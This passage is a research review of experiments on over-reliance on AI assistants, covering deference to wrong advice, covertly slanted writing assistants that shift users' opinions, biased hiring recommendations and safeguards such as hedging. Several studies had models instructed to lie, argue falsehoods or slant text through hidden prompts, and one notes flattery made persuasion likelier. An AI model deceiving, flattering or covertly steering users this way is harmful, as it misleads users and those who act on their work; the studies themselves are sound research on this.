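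Time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often. In the second experiment, participants followed it 72% of the time with a 30-second limit and 75% without one. The limit made everyone less accurate, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Rushed people who rejected the wrong advice usually gave another wrong answer. Correct advice made up for much of the lost time. Under the limit, the assistant's regular users got 71% of puzzles right when its advice was correct, whereas only 33% of rushed participants solved the one puzzle they had to do alone.

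In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and they also followed right advice slightly more often. Because the same participants received both money and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. They got 64% right without AI and 46% when the assistant was wrong, a gap of about 19 points before rounding, compared with about 12 points in the control group. The gap was larger because money and feedback had made people better at solving the puzzles themselves, so there were more right answers that wrong advice could change.

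Unlike these experiments, Jones and colleagues recorded what people believed before they saw the advice. Participants answered 30 questions and stated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. The more certain people were, the harder they were to persuade. Certainty also helped them tell good arguments from bad ones. The assistant did about equally well arguing for the truth or for a falsehood among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, but about 17 percentage points better arguing for the truth among those who were 90% confident.

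That protection is limited, because participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though people with a high need for cognition (a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) were somewhat harder. The assistant was also more likely to persuade participants when it flattered them. This held even for flattery in its opening message, which could not have been a response to the participant giving in. However, flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

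### Why experience is a poor teacher

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how far to trust an assistant over five conversations. In the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Participants were told the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment, but were never told it in the second. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

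| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Correct answers revealed | Not revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to how often the assistant persuaded participants on the fifth question. The rates of persuasion were high partly because participants felt unsure about that question. The third experiment therefore ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly and most confidently, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right before still persuaded two thirds of people, far more than the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record again made no significant difference.

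Two thirds of people gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of, after watching the assistant correct two of their other confident answers. It was reasonable for them to trust the assistant given its record, and people in these experiments were often wrong when they felt certain. People learn from feedback which assistant is usually right, and that can make them more likely to accept its wrong answers.

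Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, people sided with the assistant in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved itself. People mostly lost trust after visible errors and seldom came to trust an assistant much more than they had at the start.

People sometimes sensed that something was wrong. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when participants without feedback disagreed with the assistant, it persuaded them 48% of the time if its claim was false and 81% of the time if it was true. Yet they did not carry this doubt into the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was bad. Even a low opinion of the assistant did not always stop people from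 agreeing with it. In the first experiment, participants rated the assistant that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its side in the last conversation.

Participants were also bad at working out why the model was wrong. It had instructions to argue for false answers, but they thought it was about as likely to have made an honest mistake as to have misled them deliberately. A user who notices a bias that a deployer introduced through the system prompt may likewise take it for a mistake.

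### A third system of thought, or ordinary advice?

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), a division Daniel Kahneman popularized. Based on their results, Shaw and Nave propose AI as System 3, which operates outside the brain and can assist or replace the other two. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning, from cognitive surrender, in which they stop reasoning and adopt the AI's answer as their own.

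Their data can be explained without a third system. People who follow any adviser, whether a chatbot, a colleague or an encyclopedia, will tend to be right when the adviser is right and wrong when it is wrong. Showing that AI is different requires comparing it with another adviser, which none of the three experiments did.

The evidence that people stopped reasoning is also indirect. Among cases where people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified following its answer as surrender (73%) and overriding it to solve the puzzle correctly as offloading (20%). In the other 7%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Under this rule, participants count as having surrendered even if they read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. The count also excludes anyone who copied a right answer without thinking.

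For their third experiment, Shaw and Nave reasoned that feedback should weaken deference if deference depends mainly on how accurate people think the AI is. Deference weakened considerably, as one would expect of ordinary advice-taking, but people still followed most of the wrong advice, so the experiment did not settle the question.

Marcoccia and colleagues offer a better argument that AI advice is unusual. In earlier research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, and advice that conflicted with their own belief tended to lower their confidence. In the film experiments, people adopted the wrong answers and became more confident. But much of the earlier research used numerical estimates, where people can choose a figure between their own and the adviser's. They can't compromise in that way between two hairstyles, and many participants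 in the film experiments may have had no belief for the advice to conflict with. The film experiments had no human advisers either.

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed the questions either with GPT-5 or with another participant, who had been told to argue for a given answer. GPT-5 persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. A good record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the human advisers. When participants had seen GPT-5 be right four times out of four, it won 90% of the final arguments, compared with 55% when it had been right half of the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

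This gap may come from better arguments rather than from anything special about AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for people. Even when defending the true answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, and GPT-5 did so in 5%. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had often got the question wrong themselves, so a physics teacher might have done much better. About half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, but this belief did not significantly affect how often they were persuaded.

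In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, with no argument. It changed 17% of minds on the final question, compared with 42% for conversations. The arguments therefore mattered, since if people simply gave up their judgment to AI output, the message should have worked nearly as well as a conversation. Having a confident answer of one's own beforehand also mattered, and participants in the film experiments mostly lacked one.

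The simplest explanation is that people take advice from assistants for much the same reasons they take it from other people, and that assistants are persuasive and always available. Cognitive surrender is still a useful label, but no experiment so far shows that it needs a separate psychological explanation.

### Planted errors and ordinary use

The researchers had to prompt models to give wrong answers or look for questions the models would get wrong. Shaw and Nave instructed GPT-4o to make errors, and Jones and colleagues told their models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. Yazan and colleagues first wanted to use questions that search assistants had recently got wrong, but found that newer models could answer most of them. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three missed the hardest question,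 about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others.

These experiments therefore measure how often people accept an answer when it is wrong, not how often they end up with a wrong answer, which also depends on how often the assistant errs. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, they accept 40 wrong answers in every 100 from an assistant that errs half the time, and fewer than two in every 100 from one that errs 2% of the time.

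People may accept a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 96% of people when it argued for a false answer in the fifth. One that had been right half the time persuaded 71%. Each figure comes from fewer than 25 people, but the direction makes sense, because someone who has seen no mistakes has little reason to look for one. Improving an assistant's factual accuracy also does not necessarily remove a slant in its answers.

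The stakes were also low. Participants could win or lose only cents, and nobody had to defend an answer in front of a council. Small payments made people more careful but didn't close the gap, and nobody knows whether a threat to someone's job or reputation would. Participants also used the assistant for only a single session, whereas real users return to the same one for months.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. It looked for disempowerment, which includes cases where an assistant distorts a user's picture of reality or leads the user to act against their own values. Signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Signs that the assistant had led a user to act against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600.

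These rates are far below any in the experiments, but they are shares of all conversations, most of which presumably contained no serious error. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where the risk was minimal. If none of the distorted beliefs came from those, the rate in the rest would still be only 0.08%. Small rates can also affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume that *Who's in Charge?* uses for illustration, 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations a day.

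A conversation log also leaves out most ordinary over-reliance, because it rarely records what the user does next. Someone who believes a wrong answer usually has no reason to say so. The log of the rent-control conversation would contain a question, five accurate paragraphs and perhaps a thank-you. It would not show that the employee copied the outline or that the council then spent its meeting on side effects.

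## How slanted answers change what users write, judge and believe

A slanted answer can affect a user in three ways. It can enter her text, as when the housing employee took over the assistant's outline. It can shift a particular judgment, such as how much of the city's budget she would spend on new flats. It can also change her attitude, so that she later tells a pollster she opposes rent control. One effect does not guarantee the next, since people often write things at work that they don't believe. Most experiments on these effects compared people given a deliberately slanted assistant with people given a neutral one or none.

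### What users write

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first large experiment, published as *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. For half of them, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

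Another 500 people labelled the opinion in each sentence. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as that group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. (The ratios come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so the percentages may have risen by less than that.)

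Convenience seems to explain part of the effect, since paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions also saves time, so the fast group probably included more people who had accepted many. Participants typed 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole, so the posts were mostly their own work.

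### What users believe afterwards

After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants for their own view. Of those who had written with the assistant that favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants each shifted attitudes by about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than the half a standard deviation by which they had shifted the posts. The researchers had not asked for opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it, so they could compare groups but could not measure how any one person's opinion changed.

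Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues filled that gap with a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which had instructions to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and got no further help. On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

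In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when someone typed "In my view", the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, and people who wrote without it did not change theirs.

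Half a point is half the distance between "not sure" and the next answer on the scale. It is also an average, so nearly everyone may have moved a little, or some people may have moved a lot.

In the first experiment, about 30% of assisted participants accepted none of the suggested words, yet their views also shifted toward the AI's. It seems unlikely that they already agreed with the AI. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so participants who accepted none probably started out further from the AI's view than the others did.

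### Why writing with a biased assistant changes minds

The simplest explanation is that writers learn from the suggestions, which may contain good arguments they had not thought of. But if that were all, the list of arguments should have worked about as well as the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues add that an argument should persuade people gradually, whereas their participants' posts were already slanted in the first sentence. Neither point is decisive. People can easily skim a list, while a suggestion appears just when they are wondering what to say. The first suggestion could also appear before the first sentence was complete, so an argument in it could have affected that sentence.

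According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci names three other possible explanations. In cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, so they adjust the belief. In self-perception, people who have no firm view work out what they think from what they have written. The housing employee might conclude from her own briefing that she is sceptical about rent control. In biased scanning, the arguments people have just been thinking about come to mind most easily when someone asks for their opinion. The employee would remember neglected repairs and cancelled building projects, but would have to make an effort to think of tenants who avoided eviction.

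Biased scanning fits people who accepted none of the suggestions especially well, because they still had to read and consider one side's arguments to reject them. The other two explanations remain possible even for this group, since the suggestions may have influenced their own writing. The study was not designed to distinguish between the three explanations.

Few users noticed the bias or its effect on them. About three quarters of those who received the biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their arguments. People notice a slant more readily when it goes against their own view. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 30% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when these went against their view, compared with 10% when the suggestions supported it. The researchers had to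 infer participants' views from a question asked at the end, after the assistant had already slightly influenced their answers.

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues therefore expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others immediately after it. Neither group's views shifted less than those of participants who got no warning. The result surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation, and they do not know why theirs failed. One possible reason is that people warned about a false claim know what to disregard, whereas people warned about a one-sided set of reasonable arguments still have only those arguments. They also can't tell how far their views have moved, so they don't know how much to correct. Participants told after the task had already spent several minutes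 building one side's case.

### Dividing a budget and choosing an applicant

Chatbots influence judgments in conversation, too. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions or neither. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first plan, the chatbot commented on it, and after some discussion they submitted a final one. The largest changes came from people whose chatbot leaned the other way politically. In percentage points of the budget, they were:

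| Participants | Chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservative | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans | Liberal | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion in this task, so part of the effect is people taking advice they asked for. A language model labelled the conversations, and its labels showed no significant difference between the chatbots in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or to authority. The chatbots differed in framing. The conservative one talked more about safety and security, and the liberal one more about fairness and equality. The rent-control answer was also slanted through framing.

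In the other task, participants gave their opinion on little-known political topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. Most began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. Conservatives tend to support covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and unilateral foreign policy. On both topics, the liberal chatbot lowered support among Democrats and Republicans compared with the neutral one. The conservative chatbot raised support among Democrats but had no clear effect on Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed.

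On two topics that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and an old wildlife law, the conservative chatbot lowered support among both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which itself moved both groups in the liberal direction, although it refused to take a stance on 76% of the items in a political questionnaire. A chatbot can evidently move opinions without stating any, but this need not be a fault, because people who learn what a wildlife law does may reasonably come to support it.

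About 54% of the people who had a biased chatbot recognised the bias when asked afterwards, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. This is consistent with the finding that warnings failed, though Fisher and colleagues say their sample may have been too small to show a difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most shifted somewhat less on a few measures, but this is only a correlation and relies on self-reported knowledge.

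Nobody can show that a budget with 5 points more for veterans is wrong. Hiring offers a clearer standard, because an applicant's race should make no difference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among job applicants with the help of AI recommendations. Participants saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one person without the qualifications, whom the researchers included to hide the purpose of the study (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

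HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI moderately favoured either group, people did too. When the bias was severe, they picked the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. The lead author, Kyra Wilson, says that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious, but they apparently did little to resist even obvious bias. Wilson and colleagues also report that, in some circumstances, the recommendations could still sway people who thought they were poor or unimportant.

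These participants need not have held or acquired any racial prejudice, since anyone who simply follows skewed recommendations makes skewed choices. This matters because many employers treat human review as a safeguard. In a survey that Wilson cites, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they reject no one without human review.

### Learning a bias from examples

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people who follow a biased recommendation judge fairly again once it is gone, or learn the bias and carry it into judgments they make before seeing any advice. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each set of faces had a right answer, and exactly half of the sets were more sad.

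The experiment had three steps:

1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each and called 53% of them sad, a slight bias.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments. It called 65% of new sets sad.
3. Another 50 people judged 300 sets. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before they met the network, they had called 49.9% of sets sad. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from 51% sad in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

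The network exaggerated the bias because the judgments it learned from were inconsistent. When labels are only weakly related to the pictures, a network can improve its score by choosing the more common label more often. In the extreme case, where the labels are random except that 53% are "sad", it scores best by answering "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on such labels, and it did so. When they gave it accurate labels with the same 53% share of "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

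The bias did not grow when people took the place of the network. People who studied the first group's answers called 55% of new sets sad, which was not significantly more than the first group had. Participants who then saw these people's answers did not become measurably more biased.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment covered only one round. They did not train a new network on the judgments of the people who had become more biased, so how far the bias would keep growing is unknown. Their network also learned only from untrained people's snap judgments, whereas chatbot developers use far more varied data and try to correct some of the biases in it.

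The same study found that people can also learn accuracy from an algorithm. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by only 2 points, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were equally large relative to how people had done alone, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

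The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for a photograph of a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time, although men of all races make up fewer than half of American financial managers. A hundred participants repeatedly looked at six faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before they saw the generator's pictures and 38% afterwards, even though they saw the pictures for only a second and a half at a time. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead did not shift their choices. Nobody had deliberately added this slant, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than most. However, participants chose again soon after seeing the pictures, and some may have taken them as a hint about the expected answer.

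### When the slant goes against the stereotype

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, examined whether biased advice can also weaken a human bias. In four experiments with 782 people, participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose the traits that best fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly people associate it with men or women. The researchers measured each participant's stereotyping by how much the scores of the traits they chose for men differed from the scores of those they chose for women.

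Participants first judged 24 faces alone and then 24 others with what they believed was advice from an AI. In the first two experiments, the advice was a pair of highlighted traits that the researchers had selected in advance. Traits that matched the stereotype increased participants' stereotyping. Traits that contradicted it, such as typically male traits for women, eliminated and in effect reversed participants' original bias. But the reversal was harder to achieve, because participants followed advice less readily when it challenged a stereotype than when it confirmed one.

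In the other two experiments, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person based on the chosen traits. These descriptions also amplified or reversed the bias, and they conveyed unexpected traits more persuasively than highlighting alone. An explanation may therefore help a slanted answer persuade users mainly when the answer conflicts with what they already assume.

A photograph is almost no evidence of character, so participants had little reason to prefer their own choice to the recommended one. They also chose with the advice in front of them, so the results concern particular judgments and do not show that anyone's view of men and women changed. Replacing one stereotype with its opposite is not obviously an improvement, since participants judged strangers by their sex in both cases.

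### Moral advice

Moral questions are the clearest case of advice that nobody can check against an answer key. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *Cognition*) used everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online.

In the first study, 189 people in Britain read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas and rated what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

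The second study tested whether a bad record would make people ignore the assistant. Its 490 participants gave their view on a dilemma and then asked "AdviceAI" their own questions. It gave half of them useful answers and the rest nonsense, such as advising someone with lazy teammates to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. Participants rated the nonsense version as terrible. Everyone then received the same sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, and it changed both groups' answers equally. The average change was 18.5 points, but that figure counts movement in either direction, and because everyone received advice, it is unclear how much their answers would have changed without it. The researchers had also picked the two dilemmas on which advice had worked best in the first study.

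These results suggest that people responded to the advice rather than the adviser. The third study varied the reasons given for the advice to test whether people were weighing them. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to individual answers, as long as they seem good enough.

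On factual questions, by contrast, Jones and colleagues found that a one-line verdict changed far fewer minds than a conversation full of arguments. The questions may explain the difference. Everyone knows why people should keep promises and why $100 is useful, so a bare recommendation may be enough to remind them of those reasons. If so, participants who accepted the recommendation may have deferred to it less than the experiment suggests.

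### From individual users to public opinion

If many people use the same assistant, the small changes it makes to their texts could add up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures how language models change people's posts, then simulates what would happen if the changed posts circulated on a social network.

The researchers gave nine models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics and asked for an improved or newly drafted post. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, but the models still tended to push the text in a consistent direction. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and legal abortion, and less favourable to atheism. These shifts appeared even though the main analysis excluded any post that had changed sides, which a user would probably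 have noticed.

A model's stated opinions predict its edits only moderately well. The models gave favorable answers when asked directly about atheism, but their edits tended to turn posts against it. A test that asks models for their opinions would therefore miss some of the slant that an "improve my post" button adds to users' writing. LinkedIn offered such a feature for more than two years before discontinuing it.

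The simulated part uses a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and it is repeatedly updated by this rule:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of the opinions the person reads

The number λ is the person's stubbornness. Someone with λ = 1 would never move. Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI that edits each opinion before others read it. In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν:

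edited opinion = *m* × opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

Suppose that the average opinion on rent control is 0.40, that the AI's fixed point is 0.80, and that *m* is 0.9, so that each edit covers a tenth of the distance. The first round of edits raises the average post from 0.40 to 0.44, a one-off bias of 0.04. But people then read the edited posts, change their minds a little and write posts that are already more favourable, and the AI edits these as well. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift is

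final shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With λ = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, and the average opinion settles near 0.48. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7 and the average settles near 0.59. If the average reflects the majority, this turns a majority against rent control into a majority in favour. When people are very stubborn, the multiplier is below 1 and the network reduces the bias.

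The researchers also ran the model on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million links, using the edits they had measured in Gemma 3. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. However, the users' opinions, their stubbornness and their adoption of the AI were invented. The model also assumes that readers take edited posts at face value, while real readers may discount posts that sound machine-written, argue back or stop reading. Even a large multiple of a tiny bias can be a small shift. The result shows how a slant could grow under plausible assumptions, but it is not evidence that public opinion has moved.

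Platforms can also influence how people read each other's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt X's "Explain this post" feature from its published instructions and had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. When Grok explained posts in favour, 35% of its statements supported the post and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and only 4% for posts against. The imbalance came mainly from an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", and the researchers found no significant bias without it. They did not test whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

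### How long the shifts last

Almost all of these experiments measured people's views within the same session. The study by Williams-Ceci and her colleagues asked for opinions weeks before the writing task, but not weeks after it. Glickman and Sharot say it is unknown whether the bias they found persists.

The best evidence that a conversation with an AI can have a lasting effect is an experiment by Thomas Costello and others, cited by Landes and colleagues. Short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later. In that experiment, the model argued openly against a specific belief. A slight shift that someone picked up while writing an essay might fade sooner, particularly if they hear the other side the next day.

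A temporary shift in opinion can still matter if a decision is made before it fades. The housing employee's view of rent control may return to normal within a week, but the council will have met by then.

### Planted and ordinary slant

The planted slants were strong. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to measure the largest effect an opinionated assistant could have, so they repeated the hidden instruction before the participant's last sentence. Without this reminder, the model tended to stop supporting the assigned side when a writer argued firmly for the other. With it, 86% of the model's complete suggestions supported the assigned side. Ordinary assistants lean less consistently. In the IssueBench tests, they wrote neutrally about many political issues when nobody asked them to take a side.

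Besides the image generator and the edited posts, there is some evidence about other slants that nobody planted. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) examined models' own political leaning before that year's American presidential election. The models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump in answers about the candidates' policies on 45 topics. Voters then talked with models about politics. Among voters who had been neutral, a stronger lean towards Biden in the model's replies was correlated with a larger shift in the voter's position. The replies may not have caused the shift, because a voter who was already warming to Biden may have asked questions that drew more favourable replies.

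Most of the experiments also used models several generations old, such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Newer models may be more balanced by default, but they also write better, so any remaining slant could be more persuasive. Nobody has measured whether a weak slant over months of use affects users as much as a strong one over a few minutes.

### Newspapers, friends and assistants

This kind of influence predates AI assistants. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News, the conservative American television channel launched in 1996, persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. No comparable estimate exists for an AI assistant, and a shift of half a point on a survey scale can't be converted into votes.

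People were as receptive to a philosopher as to ChatGPT in the moral dilemmas, but much more receptive to an AI than to a person in the task with the faces. When Glickman and Sharot showed participants an answer that differed from their own, participants changed theirs 33% of the time if the other answer came from the network and 11% of the time if it came from a person. Most of this difference came from the label. When the researchers swapped the labels, participants changed their answer 17% of the time if they thought the network was a person and 32% of the time if they thought a person was an AI. The network's more consistent answers also mattered, since participants ended up with the largest bias when they saw its answers and knew they came from an AI. People may expect a computer to be good at classifying pictures and have no such expectation about moral dilemmas.

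A newspaper's readers often know its politics and see its opinions under its own name, whereas an assistant's user passes its slant on in her own text, and her readers attribute it to her. Jakesch and colleagues use the term "latent persuasion" for a language model making some views easier to write than others, possibly without anyone having intended it. Members of the city council may know that landlords' associations oppose rent control and allow for that bias when they read a landlord's letter, but they have no reason to do so when they read a briefing by their own staff.

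## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance

Warning people about a biased writing assistant did not protect them, but there are other safeguards. Developers can change how an assistant writes, deployers can build checks around its answers, employers can set rules for using it, and users can change their own habits. Most safeguards take time, and a safeguard that makes people accept fewer wrong answers may also make them reject right ones. Almost all the experiments used factual errors, so they provide little evidence about slanted answers.

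### Tone, uncertainty and directness

Making an assistant less chatty requires no extra time from users. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant. Each participant sent it one question and got a false answer. According to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, one of these answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a chatty style makes people forget their usual belief that machines lack intuition and judgment.

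Every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether a plainer style would also make people doubt right answers. It might, since a warm tone in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues seemed to raise agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones. A plain style may also be hard to achieve, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

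Expressing uncertainty could be a more selective safeguard if an assistant did it only where it was likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept the AI's move, which was right 36% of the time.

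| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

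The original messages were often vague, and some repeated the person's own words. Describing the AI's choice added about five words and let participants compare it with the piece they wanted. Hedges on wrong moves helped further, but the researchers placed them using the answer key, which a real assistant would not have. When they used the model's own uncertainty to place hedges instead, acceptance was 7 points lower for wrong moves than with the description alone, but 19 points lower for right moves. Poelitz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

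Hedging is even less suited to slanted answers, because every sentence in the rent-control answer may be correct and warrant high confidence. A precise description of the slant might work better, such as opening with "This answer mostly covers drawbacks," but nobody has tested one.

An assistant can also withhold advice when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal-finance decisions. Some had an assistant that always gave advice. Others were told that their assistant advised selectively, and it stayed silent on randomly chosen decisions. People who considered themselves experts followed the selective assistant's advice more often than the constant assistant's, apparently because constant advice tired them, while people who didn't consider themselves experts tended to follow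 it less often. All the advice was good, so the experiment did not test whether abstention protects people from bad advice.

### Assistants that ask questions

Another proposal is that assistants should ask questions instead of stating answers, so that people learn to judge for themselves. The main evidence comes from a four-week study at MIT. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people attend three online sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants did the following:

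1. They judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake.
2. They discussed the same items with an assistant based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again.
3. They judged new items without help.

Participants were about 21 points more accurate with the assistant than before the conversation. On the new items at the end of the session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reported that people who relied on AI "got worse at detecting misinformation on their own".

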